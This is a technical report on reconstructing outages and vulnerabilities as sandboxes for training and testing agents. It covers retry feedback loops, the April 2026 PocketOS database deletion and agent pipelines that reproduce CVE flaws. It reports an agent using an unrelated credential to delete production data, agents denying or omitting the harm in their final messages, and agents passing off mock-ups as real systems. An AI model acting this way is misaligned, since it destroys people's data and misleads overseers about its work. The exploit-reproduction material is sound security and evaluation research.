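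Two small programs, one of them slow, can reproduce the empty record, because that fault depends only on the order of their steps. The aftermath depended on how many leases needed replacing and how fast the manager could replace them. With 20 machines, the manager would finish almost at once, so the outage would end as soon as an agent repaired the record.

Retries are the most common feedback loop. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Requests wait so long that clients give up and send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the servers use most of it on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so requests keep timing out and the load stays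 at 1,400.

Let *C* be the normal capacity and *L* the normal load. Let *w*_L be the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and *w*_C the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Huang and colleagues prove that the system always recovers once the trigger has gone if

L < C / (w_L × w_C)

Here retries at most double the load and don't change capacity, so the limit is 1,000 / 2 = 500 requests per second. A service receiving 700 requests per second works well on an ordinary day but is vulnerable. Cutting the load to 600 during the failure would not be enough, because retries would raise it to 1,200.

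The trigger must also use up the spare capacity of 1,000 − 700 = 300 requests per second, and the interference removed 400 requests per second. The trigger must last until retries have multiplied the load by *C*/*L*, or about 1.43; otherwise the service recovers. Dividing every rate by 100 changes none of these results, so in theory a service with a capacity of ten requests per second can fail in the same way.

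### From public reports to small clusters

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 cases from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Several of the public reports were too vague to establish that a feedback loop existed.

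The team then reproduced three failures on small systems, none of which was among the 21 public cases. One was a failure at Twitter, which they could study from the inside. The other two came from Bronson and colleagues, whose examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Huang and colleagues explain that the public reports were detailed enough to identify a metastable failure but not to understand how the components interacted. Their experiments therefore show that a small system can reproduce the mechanism when the builder already understands it, but not that a public report is enough to build such a system.

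Twitter's failure involved garbage collection, which reclaims memory a running program no longer needs. During a load test, queues grew, unfinished jobs took up more memory, and garbage collection took longer. This slowed the jobs and made the queues even longer. Operators reduced the load below its earlier level, but the service recovered only after a restart. The researchers reproduced the failure on a small scale with a single Java program in a container with 1 GB of memory. They paused the program for varying periods so that requests piled up, and it got stuck more easily at higher request rates or with less memory.

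The second reproduction used a cache, a fast store of frequently requested data, in front of a MySQL database with 34.6 million entries. The researchers deleted the most popular items from the cache, and the resulting requests overloaded the database. The database's answers arrived too late for the application to save them in the cache, so the cache stayed empty. At low request rates, the system recovered even after losing the entire cache.

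For the retry failure, the researchers ran MongoDB, another database, on three servers with two processors each. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers triggered the failure by limiting the primary server's processor time.

| Cut in the primary's processor time | Duration | Successful requests per second beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | About 6,200 | Recovered |
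| 80% | 10 s | About 6,200 | Stayed broken |
| 80% | 9 s | About 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | About 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that stayed broken, clients made about 20,000 attempts per second and only about 600 succeeded. A difference of one second or two percentage points was enough to change the outcome. Public reports are unlikely to be that precise, so the builder has to search for settings that produce the failure.

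If the sandbox doesn't reproduce the failure, its training examples would also teach an agent to stop the repair too early. Huang and colleagues note that many engineers begin by fixing the trigger, for example by undoing a bad configuration change. That would be a complete repair in a sandbox with too much spare capacity, but in the real outage the agent would also have to reduce the load or stop the retries. SREGym, a benchmark that gives agents live systems to repair, includes metastable failures.

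The remedy in a report can also mislead a builder. After an outage of AWS's SimpleDB database in 2014, engineers concluded that its storage servers had stopped retrying too soon and decided they should keep retrying, which can make the feedback loop worse. About a year later, DynamoDB had a similar failure in which storage servers kept retrying. At Spotify, engineers responded to one retry failure by recording more information about failed requests, which made each retry use more resources in the next failure. A verifier based on either remedy would reward an agent for making the system more vulnerable.

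### Searching for the tipping point

Later work has made suitable settings much easier to find. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues say they had heard that the 2022 reproductions took "some heroic work to induce". Isaacs had co-written the 2022 study. Their new method starts with a mathematical model that gives rough answers in seconds. A simulation then checks the promising settings in minutes. Next, an emulator runs for hours on real cloud machines, but sleeps instead of doing useful work. The last step is a stress test of the actual service.

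In one example, a server can handle ten requests per second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. For ten minutes the load rises to 15 requests per second, then returns to five. The server stays broken if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

A full queue of 150 takes 150 / 10 = 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as clients will wait, so they retry before they get answers. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time. A server running at half its capacity can get stuck if its queue is long enough, and a builder who leaves the queue at a program's default size may remove the failure without noticing.

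In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), the server again handles ten requests per second, but clients time out after nine seconds and retry three times. A queue of 100 requests takes ten seconds to clear, just longer than the timeout. With the queue this short relative to the timeout, the failure appears only when the load is between about 9 and 10.5 requests per second. At 9.5, the queue stayed full for at least ten minutes after a temporary surge. Cutting the load to 8 cleared it quickly, although the formula from Huang and colleagues guarantees recovery only below 10 / 4 = 2.5. That limit is safe but can be far too cautious for choosing a sandbox's load.

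Alvaro and colleagues also report that modelling three or fewer servers was enough to reproduce many metastable problems at a large cloud provider. This is encouraging for small sandboxes, but the models have no files or command line for an agent to use. A sandbox builder can use them to choose settings, but still has to confirm those settings on the running system. In the emulator, for example, the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher than in the simulation, a difference Isaacs and colleagues had not yet explained.

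Besides overload, a feedback loop can make the number of active servers rise and fall repeatedly, as happened in an internal postmortem that Farahbakhsh and colleagues obtained from a large gaming platform. Each active server was supposed to send regular messages, called heartbeats, to a program called the cluster manager. When some servers crashed, the others became too busy to send theirs. The manager treated them as crashed too, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Sleeping took effect at once but waking took longer, so too few servers were running when the replacements came up, and they became overloaded as well.

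The researchers reproduced this in a model with 40 servers and about 245 lines of code. They wrote the missed heartbeats into the model as a rule, so it does not test whether overload causes them, but it does show that the relative delays matter. If a builder replaces slow virtual machines with containers that start in a second but leaves the heartbeat timeout unchanged, the new containers may start soon enough to prevent the cycle.

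### What to keep when shrinking a system

A sandbox can usually have fewer servers, fewer requests per second and less data than the original system. In Facebook's outage of September 2010, according to Gupta, hundreds of thousands of queries per second overwhelmed the databases. A sandbox needs only more queries per second than its own database can answer. The following ratios should stay close to those in the original system.

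| Ratio | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|
| Normal load to capacity | Too low, and the system recovers unaided; above 1, it fails without a trigger |
| Size of the trigger to spare capacity | Too small a trigger never overloads the system |
| Attempts to original requests | With too few retries, the load cannot sustain the failure |
| Time to clear a full queue to the timeout | If the queue clears first, clients have little reason to retry |
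| Timeout to normal response time | If the timeout is too short, clients retry on an ordinary day |
| Requests answered by the cache to all requests | If the cache answers too few, losing it barely affects the database |
| Time to start a replacement to the heartbeat timeout | If replacements start too quickly, the remaining servers stay healthy |

Suppose the original service has 200 workers that each take 20 milliseconds per request, so together they handle 10,000 requests per second. Requests arrive at 7,000 per second, the queue holds up to 30,000, and clients time out after one second. A sandbox with one such worker handles 50 requests per second, so it needs a load of 35 requests per second and a queue limit of 150. The timeout stays at one second because each request still takes 20 milliseconds. In both systems, the load is 70% of capacity and a full queue takes three seconds to clear.

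The small version will still be less steady. With random arrivals and service times, a single worker at 70% load has an average response time of about 20 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 67 milliseconds. With 200 workers at the same 70% load, requests rarely wait and the average stays near 20 milliseconds. The same trigger may therefore break the sandbox in one run and not in the next, so the builder needs repeated runs to learn how often it fails.

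The sandbox also needs to keep the original system's rules for handling requests and retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that a server could avoid the retry failure by answering original requests before retries, and that clients could avoid it by waiting longer after each failed attempt. If the software the builder chooses does either by default, the failure may disappear even when every ratio is correct.

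The builder can also shorten an outage's timeline, but the agent still works at the same speed. In Twitter's test, about 35 minutes passed between the peak in load and the operators' first attempt to reduce it. An agent that takes ten seconds per command could issue about 210 commands in that time. If the builder runs the events 60 times faster, the agent has time for only three commands.

A few failures depend on absolute size. GitLab's database failed to start because 8,000 connections exceeded a fixed limit. Gupta reports that high request rates during a 2011 AWS storage outage exposed a timing bug that made more servers fail. A sandbox could match every ratio in the table and still never send requests fast enough to expose that bug. A builder can add a delay at the right point in the code to trigger the bug, but only if the outage report includes the bug's location.

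## Rebuilding the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 from conflicting accounts

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a customer of the software hosting company Railway. Railway's platform is as private as Amazon's S3, but the agent used only a small part of it, and both Railway and PocketOS published the request it sent. The two companies disagree about much of what surrounded the request, so a builder has to decide whose version to rebuild.

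### The deletion and the recovery

The customer was PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X on 25 April, the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service such as a database. It searched for an API token, a string that a program sends in place of a password, and found one that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. Then it sent Railway a single request containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and a volume's ID.

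Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane said this took nine seconds. The deletion also removed Railway's backups of the volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental shops to pick up cars, and the shops had no record of who they were.

The data was recovered that weekend, and the founder announced it on Sunday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with the founder. Railway published its own statement on Tuesday, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026)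 noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

Nobody has published a log of the agent's session. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which grades the evidence for losses involving AI, would rate this case one level higher if PocketOS had kept matching records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls, the credentials and the backups. Anyone rebuilding the incident in a sandbox would want the same records.

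### Where the accounts differ

| Point | Crane, 25 April | Abdelwahab, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging, then a credential mismatch | Fixing something unrelated to the deleted database |
| Where the token was | In a file unrelated to the task | On the user's machine, in a configuration file |
| What the token allowed | Everything, like every Railway token | Everything in the account, though narrower kinds existed |
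| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable, with a further copy offsite |
| Result | Three months of data missing | All data recovered |

Neither description of the task includes the instruction the agent received or specifies which credentials failed to match, so the builder has to invent the mismatch. That choice determines how sensible a deletion looks. For example, the staging database might be PostgreSQL in a standard container, which sets its password only when its volume is empty. If the application's settings contain a different password, clearing the volume is a crude but workable repair, and the agent's mistake is choosing the wrong volume. If the mismatch instead concerns an expired key for a payment service, deleting a volume repairs nothing, and a competent agent would probably never try it.

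Other rebuilds have failed because of this kind of gap. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) turned 96 reported agent incidents into 108 offline tests and reproduced the harm in 89% of them. Seven of the 12 tests that never reproduced the harm involved destructive commands or cloud operations. The reports for those seven gave the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it.

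The two descriptions of the token's location are compatible, since an unrelated file in the project is also on the user's machine, but they suggest different sandboxes. If the token is in the project folder, the agent may come across it during an ordinary search, and PocketOS should have kept it out of the code. If it is in the settings of a command-line tool elsewhere on the machine, the agent has to leave the project folder to find it, and confining the agent there would have prevented the deletion.

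The accounts conflict on how far the token's power could be limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed account, workspace and project tokens, the last of which can cover a single environment, as well as OAuth for apps that a user authorises. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS picked the broadest kind, partly because the token creation process did not make the choice clear. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But the domains may well have belonged to production, and apart from OAuth, Railway's list includes no token that covers only domains. A narrower token for the production project might still have been able to delete its volume.

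The accounts disagree about backups mostly because they were written at different times. On Saturday the founder could see no recent backup, and Railway could not yet say whether it could recover anything. Abdelwahab later said that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. But according to the same statement, Railway fixed the problem by delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the request did delete some. The statement doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

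An agent deciding whether to send the request would see the same dashboard and documentation in either version. The versions differ only after the deletion. If an offsite copy exists, an agent that reports the deletion at once can help to get the data back. The verifier should still fail the attempt, because the agent had no reason to expect that the data could be recovered.

### The agent's "confession"

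After the deletion, the founder asked the agent to explain its actions and published the answer as a written confession. The agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared between environments, and had broken the rules it was given.

This text shows what the model wrote when its user demanded an explanation, not what caused the request. The model generated it by continuing the conversation, which by then included the request, the damage and the question. Unless the tool had kept the model's earlier reasoning, that conversation was the only record available to it, so "I guessed" would have been a plausible reply whether or not the model had guessed.

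Agents often misreport what they did, even though that is easier to report than why they did it. Wang and colleagues found that the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. They therefore ignored the agents' explanations and looked for causes by rerunning sessions with one element changed at a time. Agents also sometimes report harm they didn't cause. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (May 2026), the Railway user danniel-porto reported that Railway's own agent said it had erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's automated reply pointed out that the user's screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so neither had taken effect.

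A builder can check some of the PocketOS confession. Crane wrote that the rules it quotes are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, which gives the builder some basis for including them. The longest rule forbids destructive commands in *git*, the tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A request to delete a volume is not a git command. If the builder rewrites this rule as a general ban on deletion, an agent that deletes the volume in the sandbox disobeys a clear order, whereas the agent at PocketOS may only have failed to extend a narrow rule to a new case. Wang and colleagues reject any build that adds a rule, prohibition or pressure missing from the report.

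The guess about staging cannot be checked. It would count as documented in the table of documented, implied and invented detail used for GitLab's outage, because somebody published it. It needs its own label, such as "weakly sourced". *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach to the 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database. Its reconstruction includes the prompt, the command and the data loss, but marks the model's reasoning as opaque and the times as placeholders that show only the order of events.

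### Imitating Railway

The sandbox needs a small server that answers at Railway's web address inside an isolated network. The server keeps its own records of accounts, projects, environments, volumes, backups, domains and tokens. When a request arrives, it looks up the token, checks what the token allows, finds the volume and carries out the instruction. The volume should be a real disk with a running database on it, so that the rental application fails when its data is deleted.

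Wang and colleagues also built their cloud services as Python programs, but they gave agents a real shell for tests of destructive commands, because an imitation would hide how those commands interpret file paths. They also avoided tool names that reveal the test, such as `delete_prod_db`. By the same logic, the imitation of Railway should offer the ordinary operations too, including one that lists a volume's environments, because a careful agent would otherwise have no way to check before deleting.

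The least certain part of the reconstruction is how volumes relate to environments. Before the outage, Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* gave simplified code in which a volume has a separate instance in each environment, and the code finds an instance using both the volume's ID and the environment's ID. The agent's request gave only a volume ID. The volume may have existed only in production, or it may have had instances in both staging and production, all of which the request removed. In the first case, looking up the volume would have shown the agent its mistake immediately. In the second, the lookup would have shown both environments, and the agent would still have had to realise that its request would delete both instances. Neither company has said which case occurred. LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) reported a shared volume as fact, apparently based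 on the confession.

The same code suggests why the deletion was immediate. It waits 48 hours only if the caller requests a delay and supplies the user and the set of reviewed changes. A direct API request would not normally include reviewed changes. The last step runs `zfs destroy -r`, which removes a disk volume and its snapshots. Railway's later documentation describes its backups as copy-on-write snapshots, so they would disappear with the volume, as the founder saw. These explanations are inferences, because the published code covers deletions made through the dashboard.

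A builder working today also has to undo Railway's repairs, much as rebuilding GitLab's outage requires an old release of PostgreSQL. These behaviours should come from the documentation as it stood on 24 April 2026, supplemented by Railway's statements about that day:

| Behaviour | On 24 April 2026 | What could mislead a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume through the API | Immediate, with no undo | Railway added a 48-hour delay within days |
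| Deleting a volume through the dashboard | 48-hour delay | Easy to assume that the API did the same |
| Wiping a volume | Deletes all its backups | Easy to confuse with deleting the volume |
| Restoring a backup | Only into the same project and environment | A general-purpose imitation might restore it anywhere |
| Creating a token | Broad access was the easiest choice | Railway planned to make the choice clearer |

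An archived copy of Railway's documentation supplies the rows on wiping and restoring. The founder cited its sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" to explain what happened, but the agent's request deleted the volume rather than wiping it. The two operations still differed after the repairs. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026), a user who had accidentally replaced a volume, learned in *Production Data Loss* that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours but a wiped one could not.

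Railway disclosed only after the outage that volume deletions through the API lacked the 48-hour delay, in its statement and in a forum reply to sungkhum (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Documentation alone would not have revealed this. The earlier post by Abdelwahab had advertised the delay for volumes without mentioning an exception for the API, so an agent that read it before acting could reasonably have concluded that the deletion was reversible. If the sandbox includes Railway's web pages, the builder should leave that post uncorrected.

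### One variant for each credible account

An account is credible if its author could observe what it describes. The founder could see his own project and dashboard, and Railway could see its platform and the request. Each account should have its own sandbox. In the founder's, the token is in the project folder, every token has full permissions and the backups are gone. In Railway's, the token is in a configuration file elsewhere on the machine, some tokens have narrower permissions and Railway can restore an offsite copy. Because it is unclear from either account whether the volume was shared, the builder makes each sandbox with and without a shared volume, for a total of four.

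Retellings don't get their own sandbox variant because they can introduce errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key for AWS, but the outage happened on a different company's platform. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what appears to be the same outage and says the backups were unrecoverable because the same credentials reached both stores. However, the founder blamed where the backups were stored, and the data was recovered. A builder following the retelling would teach the use of separate credentials, which would not have saved backups kept inside the deleted volume. Such errors are common. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could open and corrected 76.

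A language model asked to reconcile the accounts can introduce the same kind of error. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes a summary, marked as AI-generated, in which the agent acted after "misinterpreting a routine task". Neither company gave that as the cause. The explanation reads well because it connects the task to the deletion, but nobody documented that connection. The model should instead extract each account separately and attach every detail to the sentence it came from, as Wang and colleagues do with their "claim card". Conflicts then stay visible, and a person can decide which ones need a variant.

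Even a single record can lead to different sandboxes. In the same study, a second model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first set of builds. Harm occurred at almost the same overall rate in both sets, in 11 of 30 and 11 of 33 sessions, but the two sets agreed on whether an incident had repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. With about three sessions per incident, chance explains some of the disagreement. The study suggests that a future version could fill in missing context in many plausible ways and run all the resulting sandboxes.

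In a good attempt at any of the four PocketOS sandboxes, the agent reports the mismatch and leaves the token alone. If an agent deletes the volume only when the token is in the project folder, its behaviour depends on a detail that the two accounts do not settle. The builder can still train on those attempts, but should not label them as what happened at PocketOS.

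## How often agents can rebuild a vulnerable system from a security advisory

A builder has no log of the PocketOS session to check a sandbox against. Security researchers do similar work with a clearer test of success. They have an agent build a vulnerable system from a security advisory, a short prose notice about a software flaw, then check whether they can trigger the flaw there. Their results apply to building a sandbox and checking that it reproduces the failure, but not to training an agent in it.

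Most publicly disclosed flaws have an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each flaw a number, a description and links to further material. The entries are meant to tell administrators what to update, so they leave out much of what someone needs to rebuild the vulnerable system. People can work out the missing details, but it takes a long time. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which 43 analysts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw.

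### From a catalogue entry to a verifier

Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a framework that divides the work among several language-model agents in four stages:

1. **Gathering context.** A program downloads the newest affected version of the software, the advisory and the patch, which is the code change that fixed the flaw. A model condenses this material into notes for the other agents.
2. **Building the environment.** One agent reads the project's files and describes what the finished system should look like. Another installs and starts it. A third, called a critic, reads the log to check that the installation is genuine.
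3. **Triggering the flaw.** An agent writes a small program that sets off the flaw and runs it, and another critic reviews the attempt.
4. **Writing a verifier.** An agent writes a program that runs the trigger and reports success only if the flaw took effect.

The second stage includes a planning agent partly because installation instructions are unreliable. One project's instructions gave the wrong location for files the setup needed, and agents that went straight to installing kept missing the error.

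Verifiers also needed correction. For a flaw that crashes sqlparse, a Python library for reading database queries, the first verifier searched the output for the name of an error, which any program could print. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a verifier that confirmed the installed version and checked that the error came from the library's code. For a flaw that let anyone delete records without logging in, the verifier added a record to a real database, ran the trigger and checked whether the record was gone.

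CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. All the software had public source code, and CVE-GENIE had up to three runs per flaw. It reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and frameworks, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs.

A smaller trial, which the researchers used to choose their models, shows the stages at which attempts failed. Of 60 flaws, the agents built a correct system for 32, triggered the flaw in 16 and wrote a sound verifier for 15. In the main study, 198 failed attempts exceeded the limits of $5 or 45 minutes, mostly on web applications with thin documentation. The agents never built the forum software Discourse, because its installation guide was on a website they could not open.

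When installation failed, the model sometimes built a simplified mock-up of the project and carried on, which is a more dangerous failure for anyone collecting training data. The critic could detect the mock-up, but after five rounds of feedback the model often still hadn't built the real system. In a test on 15 easy flaws, removing the critic that reviews verifiers cut real successes from 15 to 8 and increased false ones.

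### Code that runs without triggering the flaw

Web services are harder to rebuild than libraries because several programs have to work together. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three agents on 80 flaws, running each agent with three different models. The best combination of agent and model reproduced 22.5% of the 80 flaws within three attempts when given only the source code and a description.

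That combination succeeded on 63% of cases in one class of flaw found in JavaScript libraries, where setup mostly means installing a package. It succeeded on none of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query. Reproducing these flaws requires a working database, an application connected to it and often a logged-in user. The categories are small, but the agents also struggled with other flaws in services that needed several components.

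In a separate test, the researchers supplied a working system and the exact location of each flaw, so the agent only had to write a program to trigger it. The best combination's programs ran without errors for 70% of the flaws but triggered only 21%. A program can send a request and receive a normal reply without reaching the faulty code, for example if the application requires a login first.

A missing credential could stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 12 SQL injection flaws. Averaged over the nine combinations of agent and model, the success rate was 50% when the researchers supplied a login token, 28% when they told the agent to log in by itself, and 3% when they gave it no help. They barred the agents from using a browser, so an agent with one would probably do better.

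### When part of the record is missing

The CVE-GENIE paper also measured the effect of missing information by removing parts of the record for the 15 easy flaws, which the framework had reproduced consistently with full information.

| Information available | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| No advisory | 11 of 15 |
| No patch | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

Without the patch, agents searched the wrong parts of the code until their budget ran out. Without the advisory, they had more trouble with setup and verification, because advisories often include the required software versions and settings. The sqlparse flaw took two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50 to reproduce from the description alone, but nine minutes and $0.67 when agents also had the patch.

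Encouragingly, agents still reproduced 9 of 15 flaws when they had only the description and the source code. But the researchers had chosen easy cases, and the agents could infer what the description left out by reading the code, which isn't possible when the software is private.

### Higher rates on prepared systems

The highest recent figures come from *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the group that studied the 80 web flaws. After a failed attempt, a model in the framework scores both the plan and the code to distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that was badly implemented. One loop repairs the code while keeping the plan, and the other discards the plan and starts again. The framework reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in the SecBench.js benchmark and 54.3% of 230 in PatchEval.

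The benchmarks differ in difficulty. SecBench.js covers five common types of flaw in JavaScript packages, and an agent can often trigger one by calling a single function. PatchEval covers three programming languages and a much wider range of weaknesses. Language explains only part of the gap, since the framework succeeded on 63.6% of PatchEval's JavaScript flaws, 19 percentage points below its SecBench.js score. The type of flaw also matters, as the success rate within SecBench.js was 96% for one type and 46% for another.

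Both benchmarks supply the affected software, and PatchEval also supplies containers to run it in, so neither figure measures how often agents can rebuild a system. Both figures are more comparable to the 21% trigger rate in the group's earlier study than to its 22.5% rate for the whole job.

The framework's test of success is also fairly weak. Its trigger programs print a message reporting success, and the checker can accept that message as evidence. A model judges unclear cases, but none of the checker's three layers runs the program on a patched version, where the flaw should no longer appear.

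### Successes that survive the patch

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, shows how much that missing comparison can matter. The audit separates four levels: files that are available, files that run, files that produce a sign of the flaw, and files that demonstrably reproduce it. Chen re-ran all 102 cases from *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025), which had reported success on 71.

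In the main set of 87 runs, 34 produced a sign such as a crash or a success message. Chen obtained a verdict on a patched version for 30 cases, and the sign still appeared in 20 of them. Of 19 cases that Chen also tried with harmless input, 7 still reported the flaw. One program crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by misusing a function in a way that would crash any version, and a comment in its code described this as a simulation. Even before anything ran, 58 of the 102 cases contained a CVE number that didn't match their label.

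The figure of 20 probably overstates the problem because, in some cases, the old package sources contained no fix, so the supposedly patched version may still have had the flaw. Only two cases passed every test, but many of the others never went through all of them. The audit also covers a single collection made with older models. It is still strong evidence against trusting a success message printed by the generated program. The built-in checks also made the opposite error, missing 4 of the 10 signs that did disappear after patching.

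### Results from late 2026

*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest end-to-end success rate on mostly open-source software. Its framework, TAILOR, reproduced 112 of 200 flaws (56%). TAILOR handles web services separately from other software. For a web service, one agent creates the accounts, sessions and data that the flaw requires, and another then tries to trigger it. TAILOR reproduced 59% of the web flaws and 44% of the rest.

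The sample included 79 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce, and TAILOR reproduced 34 of them. Some of that gain probably comes from a newer model and a higher spending limit. Building the vulnerable system was still the main obstacle, accounting for 52 of the 88 failures. TAILOR's verifier reviews the evidence and can repeat the attack, but it doesn't require a comparison with a patched version, so some of the 112 successes may be false.

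Agents rebuild vulnerable systems far less often when the source code is not public. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. The agents had to find the firmware, unpack it and run it without the device. Five models each made three attempts at each flaw, and 8 of the 150 model-flaw pairs succeeded (5.3%).

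In 45.3% of the runs, the agent wrote a program that imitated the flaw instead of running the real firmware. These imitations often produced plausible crashes and coherent reports. Some agents never looked for the real firmware. For one Xiaomi flaw, the firmware was publicly available, but in 14 of 15 runs the agent assumed it wasn't and built a mock server. To catch these substitutions, He et al. gave credit for the final two stages only if the agent had used the real firmware.

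| Study | What the agent received | Built the system? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, web flaws | Source code and description | Yes | 22.5% of 80, best combination |
| Ullah and colleagues | CVE entry, with public source code | Yes | 51% of 841 |
| Liu and colleagues, SecBench.js | Description and affected package | No | 82.9% of 387 |
| Liu and colleagues, PatchEval | Description and prepared container | No | 54.3% of 230 |
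| He and colleagues, TAILOR | CVE number and public records | Yes | 56% of 200 |
| He and colleagues, ReproBench | CVE number, closed-source firmware | Yes | 5.3% of 150 pairings |

Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so current rates are probably higher. Better models may still substitute imitations, though, because the best model in ReproBench did well mainly by continuing to search for firmware and planning alternatives.

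In *NICE* (2026), the agent writes a recipe for NixOS, a version of Linux that builds a whole machine from a written configuration. Another researcher can then inspect the recipe and rebuild the machine. Each case has a limit of 90 minutes and $2.

### What carries over to outages

An advisory usually names the affected versions, and for open-source software it often leads to the code and the patch. Outage reports often provide none of these. GitLab's database deletion is nearly as easy to rebuild as a well-documented security flaw, because PostgreSQL is public and the live notes give the exact release. Amazon's S3 is harder to rebuild than even router firmware, because there is nothing to download. A builder has to write an imitation, which ReproBench would count as a failure. An imitation is acceptable if the builder labels it as one, but not if an agent replaces PostgreSQL with a script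 without saying so.

Nobody has published a comparable success rate for outages. The 89% that Wang and colleagues reported for incidents involving AI agents isn't comparable, because they set out to write imitations of the cloud services. With the same models, the success rate for rebuilding real software from an outage report would probably be below TAILOR's 56%, because the agent would have less information and more to build.

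Outages resemble flaws in web services more than flaws in libraries, because they depend on several programs and on those programs' history. TAILOR's division of labour therefore suits outages well. For GitLab's outage, one agent could install both database servers, apply the load and confirm that the standby had fallen too far behind to catch up, before another agent began the repair. If the standby could still catch up, the builder would know that the setup was wrong before recording any trajectories.

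When a report describes a remedy, the builder can compare the sandbox with and without it, roughly as security work compares vulnerable and patched versions. In a sandbox for the S3 outage, the mistaken command should no longer cause a failure once the removal tool enforces a minimum capacity. A verifier in security work reports success when the harm occurs, but a training sandbox has to reward an agent for avoiding it. The builder therefore needs one program to confirm that the hazard is real and another to judge how the agent dealt with it.

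## Letting a language model complete a partial record, as Terminal-Universe does

In ReproBench, an agent replaced missing firmware with its own imitation and failed. But anyone rebuilding an outage has to invent some details. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University had a model fill the gaps on purpose in tens of thousands of workspaces, the project folders in which an agent works, and then trained another model on the result. They started from recordings of agents rather than outage reports, so their results are evidence about gap filling and training, but not about how well a model reads prose.

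### From a command record to a workspace

The starting material was 359,593 published trajectories. Each records the commands an agent ran and the files it read or changed. Wu and colleagues recovered the agent's workspace in three steps:

1. **Replay.** A program goes through the recorded file operations in order and restores each file to its earliest visible state, before the agent's first change. It leaves out files that the agent created, because they may contain the solution.
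2. **Completion.** An agent receives the task and the partial workspace. It creates missing files, finishes incomplete ones and installs dependencies. Its instructions are to make the task solvable without solving it, and to avoid comments that reveal where the solution belongs.
3. **Judging.** Another agent inspects the workspace without changing it. It keeps the workspace only if the code, configuration, data and structure would let a capable agent make a serious attempt at the task.

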